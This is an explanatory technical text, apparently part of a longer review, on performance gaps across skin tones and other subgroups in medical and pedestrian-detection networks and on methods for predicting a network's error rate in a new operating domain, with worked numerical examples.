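For skin cancer, the main difficulty has been a lack of suitable test images. Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021) reviewed the public collections that developers use to train and test diagnostic networks in *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*. The 21 open-access collections held 106,950 images, of which only 2,236, about 2%, had a recorded skin type and 1,415 had a recorded ethnicity. Far fewer of the labelled images showed darker skin than lighter skin. A developer who tested a network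 on such collections could report excellent average performance without knowing how well the network worked on dark skin.

Skin-tone labels are still rare in public datasets. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review from March 2026, counts 35 public datasets, of which three include them. More than half of the reviews it covers used datasets derived from the same archive, ISIC, so results that seem to confirm each other independently may come from overlapping images.

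Researchers who have assembled diverse test sets have mostly found worse performance on darker skin. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that Daneshjou and colleagues found this gap in an earlier test on images with diagnoses confirmed by pathology. Extra training on suitable images reduced the gap. A December 2025 meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, found a pooled difference in AUC of 0.07. The gap in missed cancers could be larger or smaller, depending on the decision threshold.

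General-purpose chatbots can have the same weakness. *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (Patel Housley, Samia and Motaparthi, 2025) tested the model on 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The model's sensitivity and specificity for melanoma were significantly lower for skin types III to VI than for types I and II. ChatGPT-4o dates from May 2024, and newer models may do better or worse.

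*Do not smile when acquiring consumer selfies for multi-attribute skin profiling*, published in August 2026, found no such gap in a network that detects cosmetic features such as pigment spots in selfies. None of its eight comparisons showed a significant difference for people with dark skin. But the dark-skinned group contained only 28 to 47 cases, depending on the feature, so the test could easily have missed a real gap. If a network succeeds on 80% of 30 people, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Detecting cosmetic features is also a different task from diagnosing cancer.

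Training on more images of dark skin will probably help, but it may not be enough to make a network as accurate on dark skin as on light skin. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a 2021 experiment by Aggarwal that used two sets of 150 skin cancer images, one of lighter skin and one of darker skin. The networks trained on lighter skin were better at telling melanoma from another common skin cancer, although both sets were the same size. The result is only suggestive because there were so few images. Lesions on dark skin may be harder to tell apart in photographs, or the photographs of darker skin may have been worse.

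The group labels are also uncertain. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* points out that the Fitzpatrick scale describes sensitivity to sunlight and was not designed to measure skin tone. Two people with the same Fitzpatrick type can have visibly different skin. If labellers put some people in the wrong group, the measured gap between groups will usually be smaller than the true one, because each group's average includes results from members of the other.

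A developer also has to decide which subgroups to compare. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* reports that performance gaps in chest X-ray networks can widen where attributes overlap, for instance among Black women. A network could therefore meet a minimum standard for women and for Black patients but fail it for Black women. Dividing the test data more finely leaves fewer people in each subgroup, so there is often the least evidence about the groups most likely to be overlooked.

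### Why a gap belongs to a domain as well as a network

The invented pedestrian detector from earlier misses 5% of people by day and 25% at night. Suppose that these rates are the same for everyone, but that the car meets 90% of one group by day and only 50% of another, perhaps because many people in the second group work night shifts. The detector then misses

0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 25% = 4.5% + 2.5% = 7% of the first group, and

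0.50 × 5% + 0.50 × 25% = 2.5% + 12.5% = 15% of the second.

The gap in miss rates is eight points, even though the detector misses both groups at the same rate in each kind of light. In a city where both groups went out at the same times, there would be no gap. A developer who tested the detector there could find equal miss rates, but that result would not hold in the first city.

Real detectors can also perform differently across groups in some conditions but not in others. In the study by Li and colleagues, the average miss rates for men and women were almost identical by day, at 17.2% and 17.3%. At night, the same detectors had miss rates of 33.2% and 36.6%, a gap of 3.4 points that a daytime test would have missed.

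Some apparent changes come from small samples. Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias, because three of the four detectors designed for pedestrians no longer had a significant age gap in rainy images. But the average gap was almost the same, at 21.6 points in rain and 21.3 in dry weather. Every miss rate for children in the rain is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with a sample of 20 children. With so few children, even a large gap can fail a significance test.

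Performance gaps in turn affect how well an overall error rate carries over to a new place. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define a fair predictor as one whose results stay stable when the mix of groups changes. If a share s of the pedestrians are children, then

overall miss rate = adult rate + s × (child rate − adult rate).

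With the average rates from Li and colleagues, the overall miss rate is 23.8% + s × 20.1%, where s is the share of pedestrians who are children. That is about 25% on a street where 5% of pedestrians are children and 34% outside a school where half are. The gap between the two groups' miss rates is the most the overall rate can change when only the mix of groups changes. If the groups had equal miss rates, the overall rate would be the same on both streets, and a developer would not need to know how many children to expect. This holds only if the detector's miss rate within each group stays the same, and it changed between day and night.

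### Which fairness criteria survive a move

Medical tests raise the same problem, because hospitals differ in how common a disease is. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out what happens to a fixed network when a disease becomes more common in some groups than in others. They assume label shift within each group, so images of sick people look the same as before, and so do images of healthy people.

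Recall and the false alarm rate in each group therefore stay the same, and a network that had equalised odds in the old setting will have them in the new one. Two other common criteria lack this protection. Demographic parity requires the network to flag the same share of each group. Predictive parity requires an alarm to be equally trustworthy in each group, which means that the same share of alarms must be correct. Both depend on how common the disease is:

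share flagged = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate

share of alarms that are correct = prevalence × recall ÷ share flagged

A network might detect a disease with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20% in each of two groups. If the disease affects 10% of each group, the network flags 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of each, and 0.08 ÷ 0.26 = 31% of its alarms are correct, so all the criteria hold. If the prevalence doubles to 20% in one group, the network flags 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of that group, and half of its alarms there are correct. It still has equalised odds, but no longer has demographic parity or predictive parity.

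Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful network cannot keep demographic parity through such a change unless the changes in prevalence happen to balance, which in this example means they are the same number of percentage points in both groups. A hospital committed to demographic parity would have to adjust its thresholds whenever prevalence shifted. Under the same assumption, it could estimate the new prevalences, and hence the gaps, from unlabelled data.

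Equalised odds are less robust than the theorem may suggest, because moving a network usually changes the images as well, as happened when Pınar and colleagues took their skin networks from HAM10000 to Barcelona. The invented detector also violates the theorem's assumption, because everyone in its images is still a person but a larger share of one group appears in the dark. Schrouff and colleagues studied real failures of this kind in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), which Pfohl and colleagues cite. Equal error rates in one hospital are therefore weak evidence that the rates will be equal in another that has different scanners or sees patients at a later stage of disease.

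### What unequal results do and do not prove

The usual way to look for unfairness is to break down a network's results by subgroup, which is called disaggregated evaluation. Pfohl and colleagues argue against taking these results at face value. Their main reason is that even the best possible predictor will often perform unequally across subgroups, because some contain more difficult cases than others.

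Suppose that skin lesions come in only two appearances. Of the suspicious-looking ones, 60% are melanomas, and of the ordinary-looking ones, 2% are. These figures are the same in both of two groups. A network that sees only the photograph can do no better than learn them, and it flags the suspicious lesions. Each group has 1,000 lesions:

| | Suspicious | Ordinary | Melanomas | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
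| Group 1 | 100 | 900 | 60 + 18 = 78 | 60 | 77% |
| Group 2 | 50 | 950 | 30 + 19 = 49 | 30 | 61% |

Recall differs by 16 points between the groups, although the network reads every photograph as well as anyone could. In both groups, 60% of the lesions it flags are melanomas, so it has predictive parity but not equal opportunity. To raise recall in Group 2 to 77%, it would have to flag about 385 ordinary lesions to find eight more melanomas. The alternative is again to level down, by leaving enough suspicious lesions in Group 1 unflagged to lower recall there to 61%, which would miss 12 more melanomas.

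The gap in the example still matters to the patients in Group 2, whose cancers the network misses more often. But more training images would not help, because the photographs do not contain the missing information. Those patients need another test, such as a biopsy or a photograph from a better camera. Knowing the cause of a gap helps a developer choose between collecting more training images and using a different test.

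Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison to investigate what causes a gap. A developer picks a characteristic that might explain the gap, weights the whole population's results so that the mix of that characteristic matches the subgroup's, and compares the weighted result with the subgroup's own. In the 7% and 15% example, the characteristic would be daylight. Weighting everyone's results to half day and half night gives a miss rate of 15%, the same as the second group's, so daylight explains the whole difference. If the second group's rate had been 20%, the remaining five points would have needed another explanation.

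The method was tested on American census data, with networks that predicted either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or whether they had public health insurance. Differences in the recorded characteristics explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance. For insurance, the same characteristics were related to coverage differently in different groups, and networks that were also given a person's race or ethnicity made better predictions for nearly every group.

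A gap can still be unfair even when it can be explained. The detector may miss 25% of people at night because its developers trained it on too few dark images, but daylight would still account for the gap in the comparison. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a difficult case from one that the network has learned badly.

The critique also applies less to pedestrian detection than to diagnosis, because a photograph of a street usually shows whether a child is in it, while a photograph of a lesion may not show whether it is cancer. People could see the children in these studies well enough to label them, so a good enough detector could have found them. Li and colleagues attribute the age gap partly to children's smaller size in the images. That may be right, but a car has to stop for children despite their size.

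A more serious problem arises when the test data misrepresent the people the network will be used on. Suppose a collection includes only lesions that doctors decided to biopsy, and doctors biopsy dark-skinned patients only when a lesion looks advanced. The early melanomas on dark skin, which are the hardest to recognise, would be missing from the test. The network's measured recall could then be equal across skin tones, or even higher for darker skin, while in practice it missed more cancers among dark-skinned patients. Neither a breakdown by subgroup nor a weighted comparison could reveal this from the collection alone. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that developers have to state how their data came to include some people and not others before they can interpret the results.

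## Predicting performance from known conditions

To check a safety or fairness limit before release, a developer needs the network's error rate in the place where people will use it. Performance prediction estimates a fixed network's error rate in a new operating domain without labelled data from that domain. The result is a rate for the whole domain or a subgroup within it, such as the 17% miss rate in the invented city.

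### How it differs from related tasks

Training for better generalisation is also meant to improve performance in new domains, but it changes the network, whereas performance prediction estimates how well the existing network will do there. Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020), in *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, gave the detector Faster R-CNN extra training on street scenes from Boston and Singapore. Its recall on other scenes from the same collection rose from 46% to 67%. After such training, a developer still needs a way to estimate the detector's recall in a new city.

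Other software detects unfamiliar inputs, such as images unlike those in the training set. This doesn't measure how often a network fails, because the network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. The hypothetical detector misses a quarter of people at night even if its training images included many dark streets.

Predicting whether one output is wrong is also a separate task from estimating a model's overall performance. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, contrast performance estimation with conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers for each input and guarantees, under certain assumptions, how often such sets will contain the right one. That can help a doctor with a single patient, but a hospital deciding whether to adopt a skin-lesion classifier needs to know how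 accurate it will be across all its patients.

A developer can also measure the error rate after release, once people have labelled images from the new domain. This gives the most direct evidence, but by then the network's errors have already affected people there.

### The context method

The 2021 method of O'Brien and colleagues starts from the labelled test set. Each test example gets a loss, which for a pedestrian detector is 1 if it missed the person and 0 if it found them. The average loss is then the miss rate. For each context c, such as "night, city street," the developer calculates

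g(c) = total loss in context c ÷ number of test examples in context c.

If p_T(c) is the share of test examples in context c, the overall miss rate in the test is

L_T = Σ p_T(c) g(c),

summed over all contexts. This only regroups the test results. To make a prediction, O'Brien and colleagues replace the test shares with p_O(c), the share of each context in the operating domain:

L_O = Σ p_O(c) g(c).

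The robot-arm predictions used the same calculation, which assumes that the miss rate within each context is the same in both places.

Only g(c) in the formula depends on labels, and it comes from the old test set. The frequencies can come from weather records, maps or traffic counts. A developer who knows only the separate frequency of each condition can multiply them to estimate how often the conditions occur together, but this assumes that the conditions are independent. If half of all driving is at night and half is on motorways, multiplying gives an estimate that a quarter is on motorways at night. The true share could be close to zero if people use the motorway mostly by day.

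The formula also works for a subgroup, using that group's own context frequencies and, where the test set is large enough, its own miss rates. A detector with the same miss rates for everyone in the same light missed 7% of one group and 15% of another because the groups differed in how often they were in each kind of light.

### Choosing which conditions to use

A developer could describe an image by dozens of features, but the number of contexts (combinations of feature values) grows exponentially with the number of features. If each feature has ten possible values, three features give 1,000 contexts and six give a million. No realistic test set has examples in a million contexts, so O'Brien and colleagues keep only the few features most informative about the loss.

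They measure this with mutual information, which is the average amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the loss L and a feature C, it is

I(L, C) = Σ p(ℓ, c) log [ p(ℓ, c) ÷ (p(ℓ) p(c)) ],

summed over every pairing of a loss value ℓ with a feature value c. If the feature has nothing to do with the loss, p(ℓ, c) equals p(ℓ) p(c), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total. In the invented test set, the formula gives 0.045 bits for day or night. The total uncertainty about whether the detector will miss a given person is 0.436 bits, so knowing the light removes about a tenth of it.

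Ranking features by this number alone would select near-duplicates. Image brightness and time of day may both be informative, but a developer who already has one gains little from the other. The method therefore picks the most informative feature first and then scores each remaining candidate by

ΔI = I(L, candidate) − Σ I(chosen feature, candidate),

where the sum runs over the features already chosen. It adds the candidate with the highest score and repeats. An exact calculation would take into account how all the features interact, but the work grows combinatorially with the number of features, while the work for ΔI grows only linearly.

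The shortcut can misrank features because it subtracts all the information they share, including information unrelated to the loss. If a candidate has 0.08 bits of information about the loss and shares 0.10 bits with a feature already chosen, it scores −0.02. An irrelevant feature, such as the last digit of the image's file number, scores about zero and so ranks higher. O'Brien and colleagues defend the score for roughly independent features, which have little overlap to subtract.

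To choose how many features to keep, O'Brien and colleagues split the test set in half at random, calculate g(c) from one half, and use it to predict the miss rate in the other half from its mix of contexts. They repeat this with different splits and average the errors. As features are added, the average error should fall at first and then rise, because too few features group easy and hard conditions into the same context, while too many leave some contexts in one half with no examples in the other. They keep the number of features that gives the lowest average error. If the error never falls, the available features are of little use for predicting when the network fails.

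### Contexts that nobody has tested

Even a short list of features can leave some contexts with no test examples. O'Brien and colleagues assign these contexts the highest possible loss, which for a pedestrian detector means assuming that it misses everyone. They call such predictions conservative because the predictions are likely to overstate the number of failures.

Suppose that the invented detector goes to a city where 40% of the people it meets appear by day, 55% at night and 5% in fog, and that its test set contained no fog. The predicted miss rate is

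0.40 × 5% + 0.55 × 25% + 0.05 × 100% = 2% + 13.75% + 5% = 20.75%.

If the day and night rates hold, the detector's true overall miss rate lies between 15.75%, if it misses nobody in fog, and 20.75%, if it misses everyone. To meet a limit of 17%, for example, it could miss at most a quarter of people in fog, so the developer should collect foggy test images before anything else.

This protection applies only to contexts with no examples. If the developer had tested the detector on one person in fog and it had found them, g(fog) would be zero and the prediction would drop to 15.75%. One success is very weak evidence, since the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate in fog would still be 95%. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes a parallel method that handles this better because it estimates a variance for each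 cell as well as an average error rate. A developer can then calculate an upper confidence bound and use it instead of the single best estimate.

That method divides up the input itself rather than a list of conditions. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) illustrates it with inputs of only two numbers, divided into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. A photograph consists of many thousands of numbers, so dividing up photographs this way would leave nearly all the cells empty, and most would not correspond to any physically plausible image. Describing images by brightness and scene type keeps the number of contexts manageable but puts very different images in the same context.

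### The pedestrian experiment

O'Brien and colleagues tested the context method on a trained Faster R-CNN detector. They used BDD100K, the American driving images in which Wilson and colleagues had looked for skin-tone gaps, with 10,000 images as the test set and the other 70,000 as the source of new operating domains. They included only people whose bounding box covered at least 300 pixels. A person counted as found if the detector reported them with confidence above 0.5 and its box overlapped the true one by more than 50%.

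The nine candidate features were time of day, weather, scene type, image brightness, the brightness of the person's bounding box, whether the person was in the road, and three counts of the people in the image. Brightness ranked first, followed by the in-road flag and scene type. Time of day ranked only fifth, probably because it overlaps so much with brightness.

The lowest average error over 50 random splits was 0.63 percentage points. It came from using three features, brightness (ten levels), the in-road flag (two values) and scene type (city street, residential or highway), which together formed 60 contexts. This error is not a guide to accuracy in a new city, because two random halves of a test set have almost the same mix of conditions. If the detector missed 40% of people, the miss rates of two halves of this size would differ by about 0.7 points on average by chance alone, so a developer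 who ignored context would have predicted the miss rate about as accurately.

The new domains were a harder test. O'Brien and colleagues divided the 70,000 images into four domains by time of day (day or night) and group size (small groups, with fewer than five people, or large ones). They predicted recall separately for people in the road and people elsewhere, counting group size separately for each. They then ran the detector on the images and compared its recall with the predictions.

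The predictions differed from the observed recall by 0.5 to 2.5 points for people outside the road, and by 2 to 5 points for all but one category of people in the road. The error was much larger for large groups in the road at night, but that category contained only one image, so the observed recall is not reliable either.

The predictions were least accurate for people in the road, who matter most for safety. All of these predictions were too pessimistic, which is safer than being too optimistic, probably because the test set had too few examples. It contained 11,169 people outside the road but only 484 in it, an average of 16 for each of the 30 in-road contexts. Some contexts had no examples, and the method counted those as certain misses.

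Observed recall ranged from 47% to 87%, so any single figure would have been at least 20 points off at one end of the range. Part of that spread arose because the detector's recall was about 20 points higher for people in the road than for everyone else. A developer could have accounted for this part by averaging recall separately for each group.

The experiment also made prediction easier than it would be in practice. O'Brien and colleagues got exact context frequencies by counting the labelled pedestrians in each new domain, though they did not use any labels to find out which people the detector had missed. A developer preparing for a real city would have to estimate how many of its pedestrians will be in the road on dark residential streets, and any error in that estimate would carry over to the prediction.

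### The results on other datasets

All 80,000 images came from the same collection. To see whether the method works with other cameras, O'Brien and colleagues applied the miss rates from BDD100K to two more datasets, JAAD and Cityscapes. They took 1,031 images from JAAD's videos, which were filmed in North America and Europe. They labelled the scene type in only 100 of these images, assumed the rest had the same mix, and multiplied the frequencies of scene type and brightness as if the two were independent. Cityscapes has 3,475 images from German cities, all in daylight and fair weather.

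The predictions were off by about 10 percentage points on both datasets, and by as little as 5 for people in the road in JAAD. The detector found more people than predicted in JAAD and fewer in Cityscapes. In the invented city, an error like the one for Cityscapes would mean an actual miss rate of 27% instead of the predicted 17%.

O'Brien and colleagues call these results promising. They had expected a consistent error because the test set did not capture differences in cameras and how they were mounted. Still, a developer could not have told from the Cityscapes prediction alone that it was too optimistic. Counting untested contexts as failures did not help, because the error came from contexts that the developer had tested with a different camera.

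### Predicting misses one person at a time

Ponn and colleagues used conditions such as an object's distance, its size in the image and how much of it was hidden to predict whether a detector would find it. They described 126,000 labelled objects, mostly cars and pedestrians, from the nuScenes driving dataset using 15 such attributes. They then trained a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, to make the prediction, using 70% of the images.

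For the detector RetinaNet, the forest correctly predicted the outcome for 82.6% of the objects in the remaining images, compared with 69% for always predicting "found". It predicted 8,065 of the detector's 11,111 misses (72.6%), along with 3,195 misses that did not happen.

These two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. The forest predicted 11,260 misses, or 31.3% of objects, and the detector missed 30.9%. A predictor can therefore be wrong about one object in six and still estimate the overall miss rate to within half a percentage point. This result comes from new images in the same dataset, so it doesn't show that the forest would estimate the rate as closely in another city.

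Detailed attributes help to explain misses, but they are harder to obtain for a new domain. Size in the image had the largest effect, with recall rising from zero for the smallest objects to almost 90% for larger ones. Adults were about 10% more likely to be detected than children, in line with the age gap in other studies. One can look up how often it rains in Seattle, but not how many pedestrians there will be small in the image and half hidden behind parked cars. Which attributes seem to matter also depends on what the dataset contains. Glare seemed to have little influence, which Ponn and colleagues attribute to the lack of images with strong glare.

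Uncertainty wrappers, developed at the German research organisation Fraunhofer, fall between the two approaches. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes how they work, using traffic-sign recognition as its example. One part of the wrapper estimates the probability that the network is outside its intended area of use, for instance from the car's GPS position. Another part is a decision tree that divides the remaining situations by conditions that affect image quality, with a separate error estimate for each leaf. The wrapper combines the probability and the leaf's error estimate into a single estimate for the current image.

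A tree can form contexts by splitting only where the error rate differs, so it needs fewer of them than a grid with ten levels of brightness for every scene type. Its estimates can also come with statistical guarantees, according to *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023). To get the same kind of prediction as the context method, a developer could multiply each leaf's error rate by the leaf's frequency in a new domain and add up the results. However, two almost identical images can get very different estimates if they fall on either side of a split.

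### Later work on described conditions

Researchers have recently tried to include such predictions in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) tested a newer detector, YOLOv5, on the same 10,000 BDD100K images as O'Brien and colleagues, except those without condition labels. Their algorithm sorted the images into ten clusters by weather, scene, time of day and image quality. It classed the detector as unreliable in two clusters, which showed dark city streets at night and overcast city streets by day. Salvi and colleagues excluded both from the operational design domain.

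For the other eight clusters, Salvi and colleagues multiplied each miss rate by the cluster's frequency, with an allowance for sampling error, and added the results to get 0.23. They then applied this rate to the stopped-car case from Salay and colleagues, assuming that a car driving at 40 km/h meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres. That is 80 encounters an hour, of which the detector would miss about 18. Salvi and colleagues count every miss as a crash, although a crash in the stopped-car case requires at least 14 missed frames. The calculation shows how a condition-based miss rate can be used in a safety argument and how much the conclusion depends on the other assumptions, but it is not a forecast of crashes.

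Salvi and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could use the same conditions to flag individual errors while the car is driving. Two standard classifiers, a decision tree and naive Bayes, did no better than a monitor that raised alarms at random. The cluster-based monitor seldom interrupted the detector when it was working correctly, but it also caught very few errors, and none of the dangerous ones in which the detector missed a stopped car. Weather and brightness may be enough to estimate how often a detector will fail over thousands of images, but not to predict which images it will fail on.

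All these methods need to know the conditions in each test image, and labelling them by hand is expensive. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, had CLIP, a network that matches images with text descriptions, do the labelling. CLIP makes mistakes, and these tend to hide the conditions in which a detector is weak. Suppose that 70% of the images it labels "night" really are night images and 95% of those it labels "day" really are day images. The invented detector's miss rates would then appear to be

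night: 0.70 × 25% + 0.30 × 5% = 19%

day: 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%.

With these rates, the predicted miss rate for the city with 40% day and 60% night would be 13.8% instead of 17%. Gannamaneni and colleagues reverse the mixing. People check a sample of 60 images for each attribute to find out how often CLIP's labels are right, and the true rate follows from the two apparent ones:

night: (0.95 × 19% − 0.30 × 6%) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 25%.

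The correction assumes that the detector is no more likely to fail on images that CLIP has mislabelled, but their experiments showed that this is not always true. They tried it on a network that had to recognise people in 202,599 portraits of celebrities. For women wearing hats, the network's true error rate was 69%. CLIP's labels gave an estimate of 38%, which the correction raised to 61%. For people in hats without beards, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69% compared with a true rate of 51%.

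For language models, test questions have to be described by properties other than weather or brightness. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or specialist knowledge the question requires, and also on how hard the answer is to guess. A random forest then used these ratings to predict whether each of 15 language models would answer a question correctly. Its average AUC was 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.69 on new benchmarks.

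The forest's predicted probabilities differed from the observed success rates by about one point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. It therefore estimated the overall success rate fairly well even where it could not reliably predict which answers would be wrong, though its error on any single benchmark could be larger. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline on new material mainly to combinations of demands that were missing from the training questions, much as fog was missing from the hypothetical detector's test set.

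## Predicting performance from unlabelled data

The context method can account only for conditions that someone has recorded, so it could not account for a change of camera. Other methods need no list of conditions, because the developer collects unlabelled images from the new domain, runs the network on them and estimates its error rate from the results.

### A map of the network's internal features

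A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer computes the answer from the list it receives, which is called the image's embedding. Images that the network processes in similar ways have similar embeddings. If the network often failed on test images with a certain kind of embedding, it will probably also fail on new images with similar embeddings.

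The 2022 method of O'Brien and colleagues turns this idea into a prediction in four steps:

1. Run the network on the labelled test images and record each image's embedding and outcome. A yes-or-no task has four outcomes: a case found, a case missed, a false alarm and a harmless case correctly cleared.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the outcome from the embedding. At each split, the tree uses the one number in the embedding that gives the most information about the outcome. For each leaf l, calculate p(a | l), the share of its test images that had outcome a.
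3. Draw a box around the test images in each leaf. For every number that the tree used on the way to the leaf, the box runs from the lowest to the highest value among those images.
4. Send the new images down the tree. An image inside its leaf's box counts towards p(l), the share of new images in that leaf. An image outside the box has an unknown outcome.

The predicted share of each outcome is then

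p(a) = Σ p(a | l) p(l),

summed over all leaves. This is the context method's formula with leaves in place of contexts. Suppose that a tree has two leaves, and that the network failed on 5% of the test images in the first and 20% in the second. Of the new images, 60% fall inside the first box, 30% inside the second and 10% outside both. The predicted failure rate is

0.60 × 5% + 0.30 × 20% = 3% + 6% = 9%,

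with another 10% unknown. If the rates in the leaves still hold, the true failure rate lies between 9% and 19%.

The boxes are a loose test of familiarity. O'Brien and colleagues limited the tree to ten levels, so each box depends on at most ten of the numbers in an embedding, which had 4,096 in two of the networks they used. An image could count as tested even if it were otherwise unlike anything in the test.

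O'Brien and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. They trained pedestrian classifiers on BDD100K and applied them to Cityscapes and JAAD, and trained melanoma classifiers on HAM10000 and applied them to SIIM-ISIC. They also trained networks to tell animals from objects in daytime photographs, then applied them to CODaN, which includes night images, and to CIFAR-10, whose images have a third of the resolution. They used three network designs for each task (VGG, AlexNet and DenseNet), giving 15 combinations of network and new domain.

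They scored each prediction by how closely the predicted shares of successes and failures matched the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match, and reported that the embedding map had the best result in 13 of the 15 combinations. In six of those 13, it was the only prediction method tested, because the context method could not run on the animal images, which had no recorded conditions. In the other nine combinations, the embedding map beat the context method seven times, once by only 0.985 to 0.984. The context method did better for DenseNet on Cityscapes and on SIIM-ISIC, although it had the advantage of being given the frequency of each class and condition.

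The seven wins depend on counting every unknown image as a success. The more cautious choice for a developer checking a safety requirement is to count them as failures, but the embedding map then wins only three of the nine comparisons and ties one. Counting unknown images as successes gave the better prediction in all six pedestrian combinations but the worse one in all six animal combinations. Without labels, a developer would not know which choice to use.

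The range between the two predictions is more dependable. For DenseNet on JAAD, the predicted failure rate was 10%, or 21% with the unknown images included, and the true rate was 12%. The true rate fell within the range in every case except VGG on the animal task, where it was slightly above it.

The map can also flag individual images that fall in leaves where more than half of the test images failed. Treating the flagged answers as wrong improved the results in four of the six combinations where a network failed on at least 15% of new images. The two exceptions were AlexNet on the animal collections, where most of the failures were outside the boxes. Flagging made the results worse in eight of the other nine combinations.

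### Weighting the test examples

Importance weighting keeps the labelled test examples but counts some more than others, so that together they resemble the new data. Each test example x gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) ÷ p_test(x),

which is how common such an input is in the new domain relative to the test. The predicted error rate is the weighted average of the test losses, (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) × lossᵢ.

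Take the invented pedestrian detector, whose test set has 800 people by day and 200 at night. In the new city, 40% of people appear by day and 60% at night, so each daytime example gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 and each night example a weight of 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. The detector missed 40 people by day and 50 at night:

(40 × 0.5 + 50 × 3) ÷ 1,000 = 170 ÷ 1,000 = 17%.

The context method gives the same answer, because here the weights depend only on the light. But importance weighting can also use the images. Nobody can write down p_new(x) for a photograph, so developers often train a second classifier to tell new inputs from test inputs. If they train it on equal numbers of each and it gives a test image probability r of being new, the image's weight is r ÷ (1 − r), so an image with r = 0.75 counts three times.

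*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a simpler option, estimating the weights from groups of inputs that matter to the model's errors rather than from every feature. It also notes that most such estimates assume the correct answer for a given input stays the same. Weighting also cannot account for fog if the test set contains no foggy images to give more weight.

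### Using the network's confidence

A classifier computes a number for each class, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The highest probability is the usual confidence score. The simplest way to predict accuracy from unlabelled data is to average this score over the new images. If five images have scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, the predicted accuracy is 82.8%.

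This works only if the scores mean what they appear to mean, so that 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Neural networks tend to score too high, and more so after a distribution shift. Developers can use the labelled test set to correct for this in several ways:

- Temperature scaling divides the raw numbers by a constant T before the softmax step. With two classes and raw numbers of 2 and 0, the confidence is 88%, and T = 2 lowers it to 73%. The developer chooses the T at which average confidence equals accuracy on the test set.
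- Difference of confidences subtracts the excess seen in the test. If the network had an average confidence of 90% there but an accuracy of 80%, the prediction for the five images falls from 82.8% to 72.8%.
- Thresholded confidence looks for the score that the right share of test images exceeds. If accuracy was 80% and 80% of the test images scored above 0.75, the threshold is 0.75. Three of the five new images exceed it, so the predicted accuracy is 60%.

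The last two corrections match the test set exactly, but they differ by almost 13 points on the same new images. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced thresholded confidence in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* and found its estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, across several network designs and kinds of shift.

A single correction for all classes can still hide errors that cancel out. Suppose that a skin-lesion classifier gives these results in its test:

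| Network's answer | Images | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 900 | 97% | 95% |
| Melanoma | 100 | 62% | 80% |

Average confidence and accuracy are both 93.5% overall, so comparing them shows no error to correct. But in a clinic where the network classifies half of the lesions as melanoma, average confidence predicts an accuracy of 79.5%, while the true accuracy is 87.5% if the network's answers are as reliable as before.

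Li and colleagues built MOVAL, which corrects several confidence scores separately for each class and averages three of the resulting estimates. In classification tasks, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method. In one of these tasks, a network trained on HAM10000 to sort skin lesions into seven types was applied to seven other collections. Plain average confidence was off by 20.8 points on this task, basic thresholded confidence by 8.3 and MOVAL by 3.9.

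### Whether sensitivity can be estimated too

Accuracy is a poor guide to safety when most cases are harmless, so a hospital needs to know the network's sensitivity as well. MOVAL estimates it from the probabilities:

estimated sensitivity = sum of melanoma probabilities over the flagged lesions ÷ sum over all lesions.

The top line is the number of melanomas the network has probably found, and the bottom line is the number that probably exist. Small errors in the probabilities of the unflagged lesions can change the bottom line greatly. Suppose that a network flags 20 of 1,000 lesions, with an average melanoma probability of 80%, and gives the other 980 an average probability of 0.4%. The estimated sensitivity is

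16 ÷ (16 + 3.9) = 80%.

If the average for the 980 should have been 1.6%, the sensitivity is

16 ÷ (16 + 15.7) = 50%.

The same correction lowers the estimated accuracy only from 99.2% to 98.0%.

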